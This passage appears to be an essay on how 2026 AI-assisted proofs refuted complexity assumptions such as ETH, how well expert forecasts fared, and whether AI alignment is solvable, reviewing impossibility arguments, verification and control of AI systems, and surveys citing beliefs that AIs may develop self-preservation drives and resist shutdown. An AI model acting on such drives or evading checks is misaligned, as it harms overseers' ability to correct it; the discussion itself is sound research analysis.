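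In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced ETH, the hypothesis that these improvements must stop somewhere above zero. Under ETH, there is some fixed c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on its worst inputs. The hypothesis doesn't specify the value of c.

In the 1997 record, the exponent is 0.67n for conditions of length k = 3, 0.9n for k = 10 and 0.99n for k = 100, so the advantage over trying everything disappears as k grows. SETH was the hypothesis that every algorithm has this problem. For any ε > 0, there is some k for which no algorithm solves the problem within 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so a refutation of ETH refutes both.

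OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power of a constant times n × (log log n)/√(log n), again apart from a polynomial factor. What matters is whether the number that multiplies n stays above some floor or shrinks toward zero. Without the constant, and with logarithms to base 2, it goes down like this:

| Variables | (log log n)/√(log n) |
| --- | --- |
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 |
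| 2^1024 | 0.31 |
| 2^4096 | 0.19 |

It shrinks toward zero, so it eventually falls below any positive c that could appear in ETH, but it shrinks extremely slowly. Even without the constant, the new exponent doesn't drop below 0.39n until there are around 10^167 variables.

The comparison is much worse once the constants are included. Szeider calculated the threshold of 2^131071 for a version in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. Szeider also checked the statement proved in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted ETH too, with an algorithm that also counts the solutions.

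The refutation doesn't carry over to every NP-complete problem. Fortnow points out that it gives no faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, whose best known algorithm takes about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Translating a travelling salesman problem into 3SAT takes so many variables that the saving disappears. A subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would need a far faster 3SAT algorithm than this one.

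### Expecting too much from algorithms

For 3SUM, APSP and 3SAT, people thought that algorithms couldn't improve and they could. Matrix multiplication went the other way.

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.807 in 1969, and by August 2026 it was down to 2.371177. The exponent can't be below 2 because the answer has n² entries, and many people expected better algorithms to eventually reach 2. OpenAI's model reached 2.25 in October and proved in November that no method can go lower.

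This is a much bigger miss than the one for 3SUM. For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constants, n² is 100 million steps and n^2.25 is a billion, so the algorithm people hoped for would have been ten times faster than the best possible one. (The August record gives about 3 billion.)

The proof is about the number of multiplications and divisions of whole numbers or fractions, so it doesn't cover methods that work directly on the bits of the numbers. Gasarch says the exponent might still be 2 for those methods, although he wouldn't bet on it.

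The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was similarly hopeful. Under it, the shortest path along the edges between two corners of a solid could be much longer than Hirsch's original limit, but no longer than some fixed power of the numbers of faces and dimensions. The simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, moves from corner to corner along these edges. If even the shortest path between some corners is long, no rule for choosing the next edge can keep the method's path short from every starting corner.

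In 2026, experts turned out to have been too optimistic about two things and too pessimistic about three. Two claims that certain problems are hard, VP ≠ VNP and the Unique Games Conjecture, also turned out true. So "experts were too pessimistic about algorithms" isn't a good summary of the year.

### Williams's table, scored

Numerical estimates from before the results are rare. *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) complained that, apart from P versus NP itself, data on what people would bet was scant. That makes Williams's list of fourteen likelihoods especially useful. Four of the fourteen have been settled:

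| Statement | Williams's credence | Outcome | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETH | 0.70 | False | 0.4900 |
| SETH | 0.25 | False | 0.0625 |
| NSETH | 0.15 | False | 0.0225 |
| L ≠ RL | 0.05 | False | 0.0025 |

His Brier score is 0.144, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 0.5 every time. A colleague who agreed with the papers that called ETH and SETH widely believed, and gave the four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, would have scored 0.43.

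But these aren't four separate tests. One algorithm refuted the first three statements, because NSETH implies SETH and SETH implies ETH.

Counting only ETH and L ≠ RL gives a score of 0.246, which is hardly better than guessing. Averaging the three linked gaps first, and then averaging the result with L ≠ RL, gives 0.097. Neither method is obviously right. Williams was wrong about ETH, and his score depends on how much credit he gets for having doubted the stronger versions. If ETH and L ≠ RL are independent, he gave this combination of outcomes a probability of 0.3 × 0.95, or about 29%. That is not a bad forecast, but it would take many more like it to show that he is well calibrated.

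The entries settled so far are also a skewed sample, because a claim that computers can't do something is usually easier to refute with an algorithm than to prove. All four settled entries made such a claim and turned out false, and most of the ten still open make one too. Aaronson noticed that NEXP ⊄ P/poly, which Williams put at 97%, was missing from OpenAI's October release, "surely not for lack of trying". A reckless skeptic who gave every entry on the list 5% would have a nearly perfect score today, but a terrible one if the other ten are true.

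### One for four

Gasarch wrote his draft before he knew the answers and published it unchanged after all three assumptions had been refuted, so it avoids one of the usual problems with remembered beliefs. He had also believed the Unique Games Conjecture and, counting it, gave himself a score of "1-for-4". He and two co-authors had just published a textbook with chapters on the three refuted assumptions.

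If he had given each of the four a credence of 0.9, his Brier score would be 0.61. That overstates how badly he did, because he might never have dug out the draft if the three assumptions had survived, and people whose old drafts turned out right have less reason to publish them. His fourth belief in the draft, P ≠ NP, is still open, so it doesn't count.

He also kept track of *when* he had expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture:

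| Year of forecast | Proof expected by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 2011 | Wrong |
| 2016 | 2026 | Right |
| 2026 | 2046 | Right, but he had 10 to 20 years in mind |

The last forecast is a good example of how a prediction can be correct and still be badly off. Gasarch said so himself.

The timing of the 2026 results seems to have surprised far more people than the fact that they were true. One of OpenAI's October results was that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they might have been. This follows from the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody who believed the hypothesis could have been surprised that it was true. But Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of a proof as "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had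 imagined proving it without also getting the full Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis followed 45 days later.

Gasarch had the same experience with the Erdős–Turán conjecture, which says that if the reciprocals of a set of positive whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask had proved it for sequences of three numbers in 2020. Gasarch thought people might be able to prove it for four but not for anything longer, but OpenAI's model proved it for every length. He also wrote that he was surprised somebody had proved a better lower bound in a coloring problem, though not that the bound was true.

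Judging whether a conjecture is true takes different evidence from judging when it will be proved. Checking trillions of zeros gives some evidence about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but almost none about how hard it is to prove. Mathematicians had estimated difficulty mostly from people's failed attempts, before AI systems had tried.

### Overconfident, or only slightly wrong?

The refutations can be read as a sign that experts were overconfident about the limits of algorithms. The same paper refuted the 3SUM and APSP conjectures, so they count here as one failure and ETH as a second. A theorist who had given each of the three assumptions a 90% chance of being true would have put the probability of two failures at 0.1², or 1%, while one who had given each a 60% chance would have put it at 0.4², or 16%. On this evidence, 60% looks like a much better level of confidence.

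The comparison is unfair to the first theorist, though. A refutation needs only one algorithm, but nobody knows how to prove that 3SUM takes n² steps on an ordinary computer, so true assumptions of this kind stay open. If theorists held twenty independent assumptions with 90% confidence each, they should have expected two to fail. A fair comparison would need a list of all the comparable assumptions, including the surviving ones, and there doesn't seem to be one.

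The other reading is that the experts were barely wrong. No programmer will notice the difference between n² and n^1.9992. Fortnow says that no version of the ETH refutation will ever beat CDCL, the method behind existing satisfiability software. Most complexity theorists would presumably have predicted that nobody would find a *useful* improvement on any of the three problems, and so far they'd be right.

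This is a reasonable defense of what the theorists believed about practice, but a less convincing one of the conjectures, which they had deliberately stated with no margin because they wanted exact conclusions. The small speedup for 3SUM now applies to every problem equivalent to it. Many theorems that began "if ETH is true" can no longer rely on that assumption. Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true but now need another argument.

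The refutations also weaken the evidence for the approximate versions. People believed that 3SUM takes about n² steps because a long search for a faster algorithm had failed. We now know that a faster one exists, so the search was less thorough than it seemed, and its failure to find an n^1.5 algorithm is weaker evidence too. (In the failed-search formula, q has gone down.) Small improvements also sometimes grow, as the one to integer multiplication did within weeks.

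The two readings are more compatible than they seem. The assumptions that fell put the limit exactly where the best known algorithm was, so any improvement would refute them. VP ≠ VNP required only that the permanent take more than polynomially many operations, so it would have survived many improvements in how people compute it. P ≠ NP leaves similar room, since 3SAT algorithms could become enormously faster than OpenAI's and still not be polynomial. At least in these few cases, experts did better at judging that a limit existed than at saying exactly where it was.

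ETH doesn't fit this pattern perfectly, because it allowed any c above zero and so wasn't tied to the best known algorithm. But it did specify a particular form of growth, and the growth rate in the refutation was just below it.

Theorists are already proposing replacements. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) announces one in its title. Gasarch suggests assuming that 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps, that APSP takes at least about n^2.5, and that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. He expects the 3SUM assumption to last "until AI gives an O(n^1.499999) algorithm". All three allow for faster algorithms than the old assumptions did.

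## What "alignment is solvable" could mean, and what has been proved

Complexity theorists can compare their credences in P ≠ NP because they all mean the same thing by it. People who discuss whether alignment is solvable often don't, and a credence means little until somebody says which statement it is about. These three are easy to confuse:

- A: Some highly capable AI system that is reliably aligned could exist.
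- B: A general procedure could certify, for any AI system, whether that system is aligned.
- C: People could find a method for building an aligned system and have good grounds to trust it before they rely on it.

Most of the impossibility theorems are about B. Somebody deciding whether to build a highly capable system needs C.

"Reliably" also has to be defined with a number. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, considers a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions, or about every 11.6 days. So A is a family of statements, one for each failure rate, and someone could reasonably assign a probability of 99% to one of them and 1% to another.

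### How the three statements are related

C implies A, because a method for building aligned systems has to produce at least one. A doesn't imply C, because an aligned system might be possible even if nobody will ever find it, or nobody could tell it apart from a misaligned one.

B is of limited use on its own, because it would be true even if A were false. A procedure for checking whether a system is both highly capable and aligned could then answer "no" every time and always be right. If A and B were both true, C would follow in principle. You could list all possible programs, run the procedure on each and stop at the first "yes". This might take longer than the age of the universe, but time doesn't matter for solvability in principle.

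C doesn't require B, though, because engineers only have to vouch for the system they build. Refuting B therefore leaves both A and C open.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that refutes B for arbitrary programs. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program does with its inputs, not on how its code is written. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

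The proof uses Turing's result about the halting problem. Suppose you had a procedure that always recognized alignment. Take any program M, with its input fixed, and a program S that you know is aligned. Now write a new program that does the following:

1. Whatever its input, it first runs M and throws away the result.
2. If M stops, it does whatever S would do with the input.

If M stops, the new program behaves exactly like S, so it is aligned. If M never stops, the new program never answers. If a program that never answers doesn't count as aligned, you could use the procedure to find out whether M stops, which Turing showed is impossible in general. If such a program does count as aligned, because it is at least harmless, you can replace S with a program you know is misaligned. The new program is then misaligned if M stops and aligned if it doesn't, so you could again use the procedure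 to find out whether M stops.

This proof isn't specific to AI. It also shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is a working calculator, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people build reliable calculators anyway.

The theorem also applies only if at least one program has the property. If the property is being highly capable and aligned, Rice's theorem refutes B only if A is true, because if no program had the property, a procedure that always answers "no" would be correct. With this definition, exactly one of A and B is true, so Rice's theorem can't prove that aligned AI can't exist.

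It also applies only to procedures that always give a correct yes or no. A procedure that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right every time it says yes. Proof checkers already work roughly like this, since they accept a program only if it comes with a valid proof.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to extend the impossibility to finite machines and to systems that rewrite themselves. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check everything it might do. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for a single fixed machine, although the check may be far too slow. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can confirm every statement that holds for all finite structures, so no general method can certify all finite machines at once.

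Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. The paper also concludes that only systems whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose a chess program rewrites itself every night, switching between two strategies, and someone has proved that both make only legal moves. Its behavior keeps changing, but we know it will never make an illegal move. Gumbau Mezquita would probably call this program narrow, but then the conclusion depends on the definition of "narrow" and not on Rice's theorem.

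*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws on Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Some questions about such a system are undecidable, but its safety need not be one of them. For example, if a computer's only connection to the world is a lamp, we can know that it will never unlock the front door, even if it can run any program.

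### Systems that come with a proof

Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but they argue that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems. People can instead start with components proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, much as mathematicians derive theorems from axioms.

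An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives a simple way to construct a system that never produces an output its "judge" would reject. The judge is a program that looks at an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. You run the AI system and show its output to the judge. If the judge rejects it, you substitute a dull answer that the judge accepts.

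The AI system has to finish running, because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. A language model with a length limit on its answers always finishes, but an agent that calls the model in a loop might not. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent to stop.

Their title is only partly right. If every input is L bits long, you can test all 2^L inputs, so alignment with the judge is decidable. For 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, this takes as many checks as the dinner party with 300 guests. If inputs can have any length, alignment can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, a program could take a number n, run some program M for n steps, and give an unacceptable output only if M has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it is safe for every n only if M never stops, and no algorithm can decide for every M whether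 it stops. The construction with the judge avoids this difficulty because it makes the outputs acceptable without requiring anyone to verify the original system.

The larger assumption Melo and colleagues make is that somebody has already written the judge, a program that captures what people want. They set aside the question of how to write it. Given such a judge, their construction is good evidence for A, although the system might not be very capable if it often has to fall back on the dull answer. A judge that looks at outputs one at a time might also approve every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole.

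*Position Paper* (2025), on what to expect from generally intelligent agents, doubts that anyone could write the judge, because people don't share one set of values that could be rigorously defined. It considers a universally aligned AI no more realistic than a universally aligned human being. This objection is strong against a judge meant to satisfy everybody, but weaker against one that forbids only what nearly everybody would forbid, such as killing the users. Even that judge would be hard to write as a program.

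In principle, C requires only a formal definition of alignment that people have good reason to accept and one highly capable system that provably meets it. A computer could find the proof by checking all possible proofs in order. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, but nobody has such a definition.

### The cost of agreeing on many values

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on what is good. The model has N agents and M tasks. For each task, a function gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their expected values are very likely to be within some small distance ε of each other.

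Nayebi first assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, communicate without errors and have unlimited computing power. Such agents always succeed after at most about

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of states in the largest task and δ is the chance of failure they will tolerate. For one person, one AI and one task, with ε and δ both 0.1, this comes to roughly D + 10,000, leaving out constant factors. But if 300 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the world, D is 2^300. Nayebi concludes that agreement is impractical for tasks like this, even between ideal agents.

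The formula is an upper bound, so it doesn't support that conclusion. That many messages are enough, but fewer might do, just as trying all 2^300 guest lists is enough to solve the dinner party puzzle but may not be necessary. Nayebi's *lower* bound is that some sets of tasks require at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication, and D doesn't appear in it. With one person, one AI, 1,000 separate values and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 27,000 bits, or roughly a page of text, again leaving out constants.

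(The N² also looks too high for the example in the proof, where the agents have to agree on a scaled sum of their private numbers. They could pass a rounded running total down the line and then send the answer back, which takes about 2N messages.)

The lower bound is enormous only if the number of unrelated values is enormous. In Nayebi's example the tasks are unrelated, since each has its own numbers and learning about one reveals nothing about the rest. Human values are probably related to one another, in the way that someone who knows you would hate to lose your left hand can guess how you feel about losing your right.

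Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, which can still reach agreement but may need exponentially longer. These results are about the resources that one route to C requires, and they don't refute any of the three statements. They are mildly encouraging for solvability in principle, because the agents do eventually agree. But agreement doesn't guarantee alignment, since an AI system could know exactly what you value and still not act on it.

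### The Alignment Trap

Yao makes the boldest claim of these papers, that aligning AI by machine learning involves a logical contradiction. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behavior, but that training a safe system takes examples covering all those rules, which nobody can produce without the list.

If this argument worked, it would also rule out programs that learn to recognize cats, because nobody can list the rules for that either. Learning from examples is useful because learners can often handle new cases. Yao is right that examples alone can't guarantee *perfect* behavior in every new case, but the lack of a guarantee isn't a contradiction.

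Yao adds five mathematical arguments:

| Claim | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Safe networks take up zero volume among all possible networks | A network that is safe by a wide margin stays safe after small changes |
| Verifying that a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete | This is about arbitrary systems, and it makes verification slow only if P ≠ NP |
| Learning about a one-in-a-million disaster takes more than a million real-world samples | People can also learn from simulations and descriptions |
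| Safety rules contain more information than a feasible network can store | The proof sketch estimates neither quantity |
| Training for capability generally makes a system less safe | The sketch describes a tendency, which other training might counteract |

The paper's own experiment contradicts the claim about zero volume. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If the safe policies had zero volume, the expected number would be zero. Even a correct proof of zero volume wouldn't refute A. Whole numbers take up zero length on the number line, but they are easy to find if you aren't choosing points at random.

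Another of Yao's theorems relies on counting behaviors, but a behavior can be rare among all possible ones and still be easy to build. Suppose a system answers yes or no to every m-bit input, and only one pattern of answers is safe. There are 2^(2^m) possible patterns, so for m = 10 the safe one is about one in 2 × 10^308. The pattern that correctly identifies which ten-digit binary numbers are even is just as rare, and a beginner can write a program that produces it.

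The verification result is of a standard kind and looks sound. Yao turns any logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. A fast verifier for every system could therefore quickly check all such formulas, which would imply P = NP. This refutes a fast version of B if P ≠ NP, so part of the case against alignment depends on an unproven conjecture. The result is also weaker than Rice's theorem, because a slow but correct verifier exists.

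Yao first argues for a logical impossibility, but the proofs support only the paper's later description of the results as "not a declaration of impossibility." In the same later discussion, Yao recommends looking for systems that are safe by construction.

### Informal arguments against possibility

Remmelt Ellen, who credits Forrest Landry as a mentor, argues that a different thing is impossible, which is keeping AI safe once it can maintain and reproduce its own parts without people. Some control process would have to detect the AI's effects on the world, predict where they will lead and correct the harmful ones. Ellen argues that this process could only ever track a tiny fraction of those effects.

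The second step resembles natural selection. Some parts will happen to have effects that help them persist and multiply, and these will become more common over time, whether or not any system intends this. Machines tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do, so the parts would gradually change the planet in ways that suit them and kill us. Ellen claims that this outcome becomes certain given enough time.

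This is an argument against a much stronger version of A, in which the system *and all its successors* stay safe indefinitely. Even then, a risk that never reaches zero doesn't make catastrophe certain. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years is about 0.004%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that an impossibility proof would have to rule out a low *cumulative* chance of failure over many rounds of self-modification. Ellen would have to show that control can't improve fast enough to keep the total risk small, but gives only an informal argument for that. Designers could also weaken the selection, for example by checking every copy of a program against the original.

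Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from prediction, which they consider more basic than alignment. You can't know that a system is aligned unless you can predict whether its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes. You can do this without predicting every action, just as you can expect the Go program AlphaGo to win without knowing its next move.

They argue that the behavior of highly intelligent systems cannot be predicted with certainty. Suppose a fairly simple test could tell you for certain whether a system will decide to do something harmful. A sufficiently intelligent system could run the test on itself and know its decision for certain before thinking about it. They hold that this is impossible for any reasoner, because a decision depends on weighing the reasons, and conclude that no such test exists.

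The premise about reasoners seems too strong. A chess program can predict with certainty that its next move will be legal before it has considered any moves, because it only considers legal ones. If a system never considered harmful actions, we could predict its safety in the same way. But harm is harder to define than legality in chess.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that their argument doesn't cover predictions that are merely very likely to be right. People often make such predictions about themselves, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. So the argument at most rules out a version of C in which "good grounds" means proof. They reply that when the stakes are this high, a probabilistic method should come with a provable margin of error, and that nobody has such a method for generally intelligent systems. I think this is their best point, but it doesn't show that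 such a method is impossible.

They also cite the good regulator theorem, according to which anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. They infer that a controller for a highly intelligent AI would be about as complex as the AI and would need controlling just as much. But how complex the model has to be depends on what you are trying to control. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without modeling the furniture.

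### Informal arguments for possibility

Yudkowsky has long argued from the number of possible minds. A trillion bits are enough to describe 2^(1,000,000,000,000) different minds, so a claim that *every* mind has some trait has that many chances to be false, and a claim that *some* mind does has that many chances to be true. It would then be surprising for no highly capable mind to have the goals we want.

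Large numbers aren't enough by themselves. There are infinitely many fractions, but none of them squares to 2. The argument works only if nothing about high capability rules out good goals, and the two sides disagree about that.

A related argument is that if you could copy the kindest and wisest person you know into a computer and run the copy 10,000 times faster, you would seem to have a highly capable aligned system. The usual objection is that nobody knows whether the copy would stay kind with that much power, and even if it did at 10,000 times the speed, it might not at 20,000.

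Another, more mathematical argument needs only two assumptions. Suppose an AI system will face a finite number of possible situations, where a situation includes everything it has observed so far. Suppose also that each situation allows at least one acceptable action. (Melo and colleagues assume nearly the same thing about their judge.) Then there is a table that lists an acceptable action for every situation, and a program that follows the table never does anything unacceptable. The table can even list the most useful acceptable action for each situation.

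This proves A only in the weak sense that the system exists as a mathematical object. A system that has observed 1,000 bits could be in any of 2^1000 situations, so nobody could build the table. A physical system has to produce the same actions from something much smaller, and the argument doesn't show that it can. This gap between existence and construction resembles Donald Knuth's idea that P might equal NP because of an algorithm nobody will ever know.

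In 2022 Yudkowsky imagined having a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contained the simple ideas that actually work. With it, he thought, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. His view shows how far apart A and C can be, because he is confident that alignment is possible in principle but very pessimistic that people will manage it in time. In most fields, people find out which ideas work by trying many that don't, and he doubts that we would survive doing this with an AI system more capable than we are. Imagining the textbook isn't evidence that it could exist, since someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine could imagine one too.

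### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Most of these arguments can't be settled because nobody has stated them precisely enough to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants heuristic estimators for neural networks, has tried to state precisely one of its own hopes, that whatever a trained network does has an explanation.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* begins with Timothy Gowers's suggestion that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation, even if not a proof.

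To make this precise, ARC uses reversible circuits, in which no two inputs give the same output. Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

Suppose n = 10, so the circuit has 30 bits. About a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of their outputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros. You would therefore expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445). Some circuits do produce none because of how they are built. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

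The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists that takes a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as an explanation. It doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may accept some circuits that lack the property.

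Without this allowance, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that "no" answers to NP problems have short proofs too. For any formula with n variables, like the one for the dinner party, we can build a circuit that reads the values of the variables from its first n bits and leaves those bits unchanged. The circuit also leaves its last n bits unchanged if the values satisfy the formula, and flips them otherwise. An input ending in n zeros then keeps those zeros only if its first n bits are a solution. So the circuit has the property exactly when the formula has no solution, and a checker that never made mistakes would provide short proofs that formulas have no solution. Aaronson counted such proofs among the astonishing consequences of P = NP.

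ARC needed several attempts to find this statement. An early version was about circuits that always output 1, but a checker could meet its conditions by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without any explanation. ARC would revise the current version too if someone found a similar trick. If the conjecture turned out false for a more interesting reason, ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in this sense and change its research direction. Few other hopes about alignment come with a mathematical result that would count against them.

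ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023. The forum version of *a computational no coincidence principle* describes belief in it as "at least partly load-bearing" for the whole research agenda. In 2025, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies versions of itself that tolerate far fewer mistakes.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) tried to bring the conjecture closer to real AI. They looked for untrained networks that behave like random functions, so that a rare property would again be a surprise. In their analysis, very wide and deep networks do this if the function each artificial neuron applies is nonlinear and averages to zero over random inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not average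 to zero unless you subtract a constant. They suggest a new version of the conjecture for such networks and are agnostic about whether it is true. If it is false, they write, incomprehensible circuits could be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. Someone might still find a checker that appears to work.

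Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't give the Alignment Research Center (ARC) what it needs for C, because the conjecture is only that good advice exists, and somebody also has to find it. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast observer learns anything from the code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, studying the finished network might be hopeless. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to get around this by watching the network during training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms. But it says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and it calls continued failure "a huge red flag."

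In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it "very likely" that the behavior of neural networks has good explanations, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, because it would have to do so before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

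## What AI researchers say about solvability

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether alignment is possible in principle, so Gasarch's polls have no real counterpart in AI research. The closest surveys asked how hard alignment is, or whether people are on track to solve it in time. A researcher who answers "very hard" or "not on track" might think alignment is impossible, or possible but a century away.

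### Harder than other problems in AI

AI Impacts ran the largest of these surveys in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report 2,778 replies from people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they reached. Some respondents read a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that a highly capable system will give you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. The next questions included "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full answers:

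| Answer | Share of 1,274 replies |
| --- | --- |
| Much harder | 21% |
| Harder | 36% |
| As hard | 30% |
| Easier | 10% |
| Much easier | 3% |

A small majority (54%) also called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But only 31% of respondents considered it more valuable to work on than other AI problems, while 30% considered it less valuable.

The options didn't include "impossible", so someone who thought alignment was impossible would probably have chosen "much harder". But so would someone who thought it would just take a very long time. The 21% is at best a rough upper limit on the share who thought it impossible. If Gasarch had asked how hard P versus NP was compared to other problems in complexity theory, nearly everyone would have said "much harder", and he still wouldn't have known whether they thought P equals NP.

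These researchers also misjudged how hard some other problems would be for AI. They gave AI less than an even chance of being able to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem within ten years. Three years later, as Aaronson mentions, AI had settled one of those problems by constructing a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

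### Surveys of smaller groups

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, whom it recruited almost entirely through a post on LessWrong. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that respondents generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment. This is a question about success in time. Most respondents didn't expect human-level general AI within five years, so their doubts weren't just about having very little time left. (AE Studio favors neglected approaches to alignment and took the result as a reason to pursue them.)

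For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and got 111 replies. Respondents rated nine statements. Several were about whether people will be able to control AI, but none was about solvability. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
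| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Field found that people who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think the risks were overstated and to know less about alignment research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

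In Gasarch's 2019 poll, people who had thought hard about P versus NP were even more sure of the majority answer than everyone else. In Field's survey, the specialists disagreed with the majority. They may know something the others don't, but people who already worried about AI were also more likely to become safety researchers, and seven replies are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

### Catastrophe and impossibility

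The numbers that AI researchers do give are mostly probabilities of catastrophe. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports such probabilities from a May 2021 survey of people at OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organizations. These numbers don't measure how likely it is that alignment is impossible. Someone certain that alignment is possible might still give catastrophe a 25% chance, because companies might find the method too late or not use it. The chance might be only 5% for someone certain that alignment is impossible, if they expect governments to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

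The post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI even if alignment is that easy. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in Transformer, thinks the world could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7% with enough political will and investment. More effort can lower the risk, but it can't affect whether alignment is possible in principle. Russell said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it unless regulation forces them to.

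Transformer also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so it is mostly about how well existing methods will work. Someone could accept it without taking a view on whether perfect methods exist.

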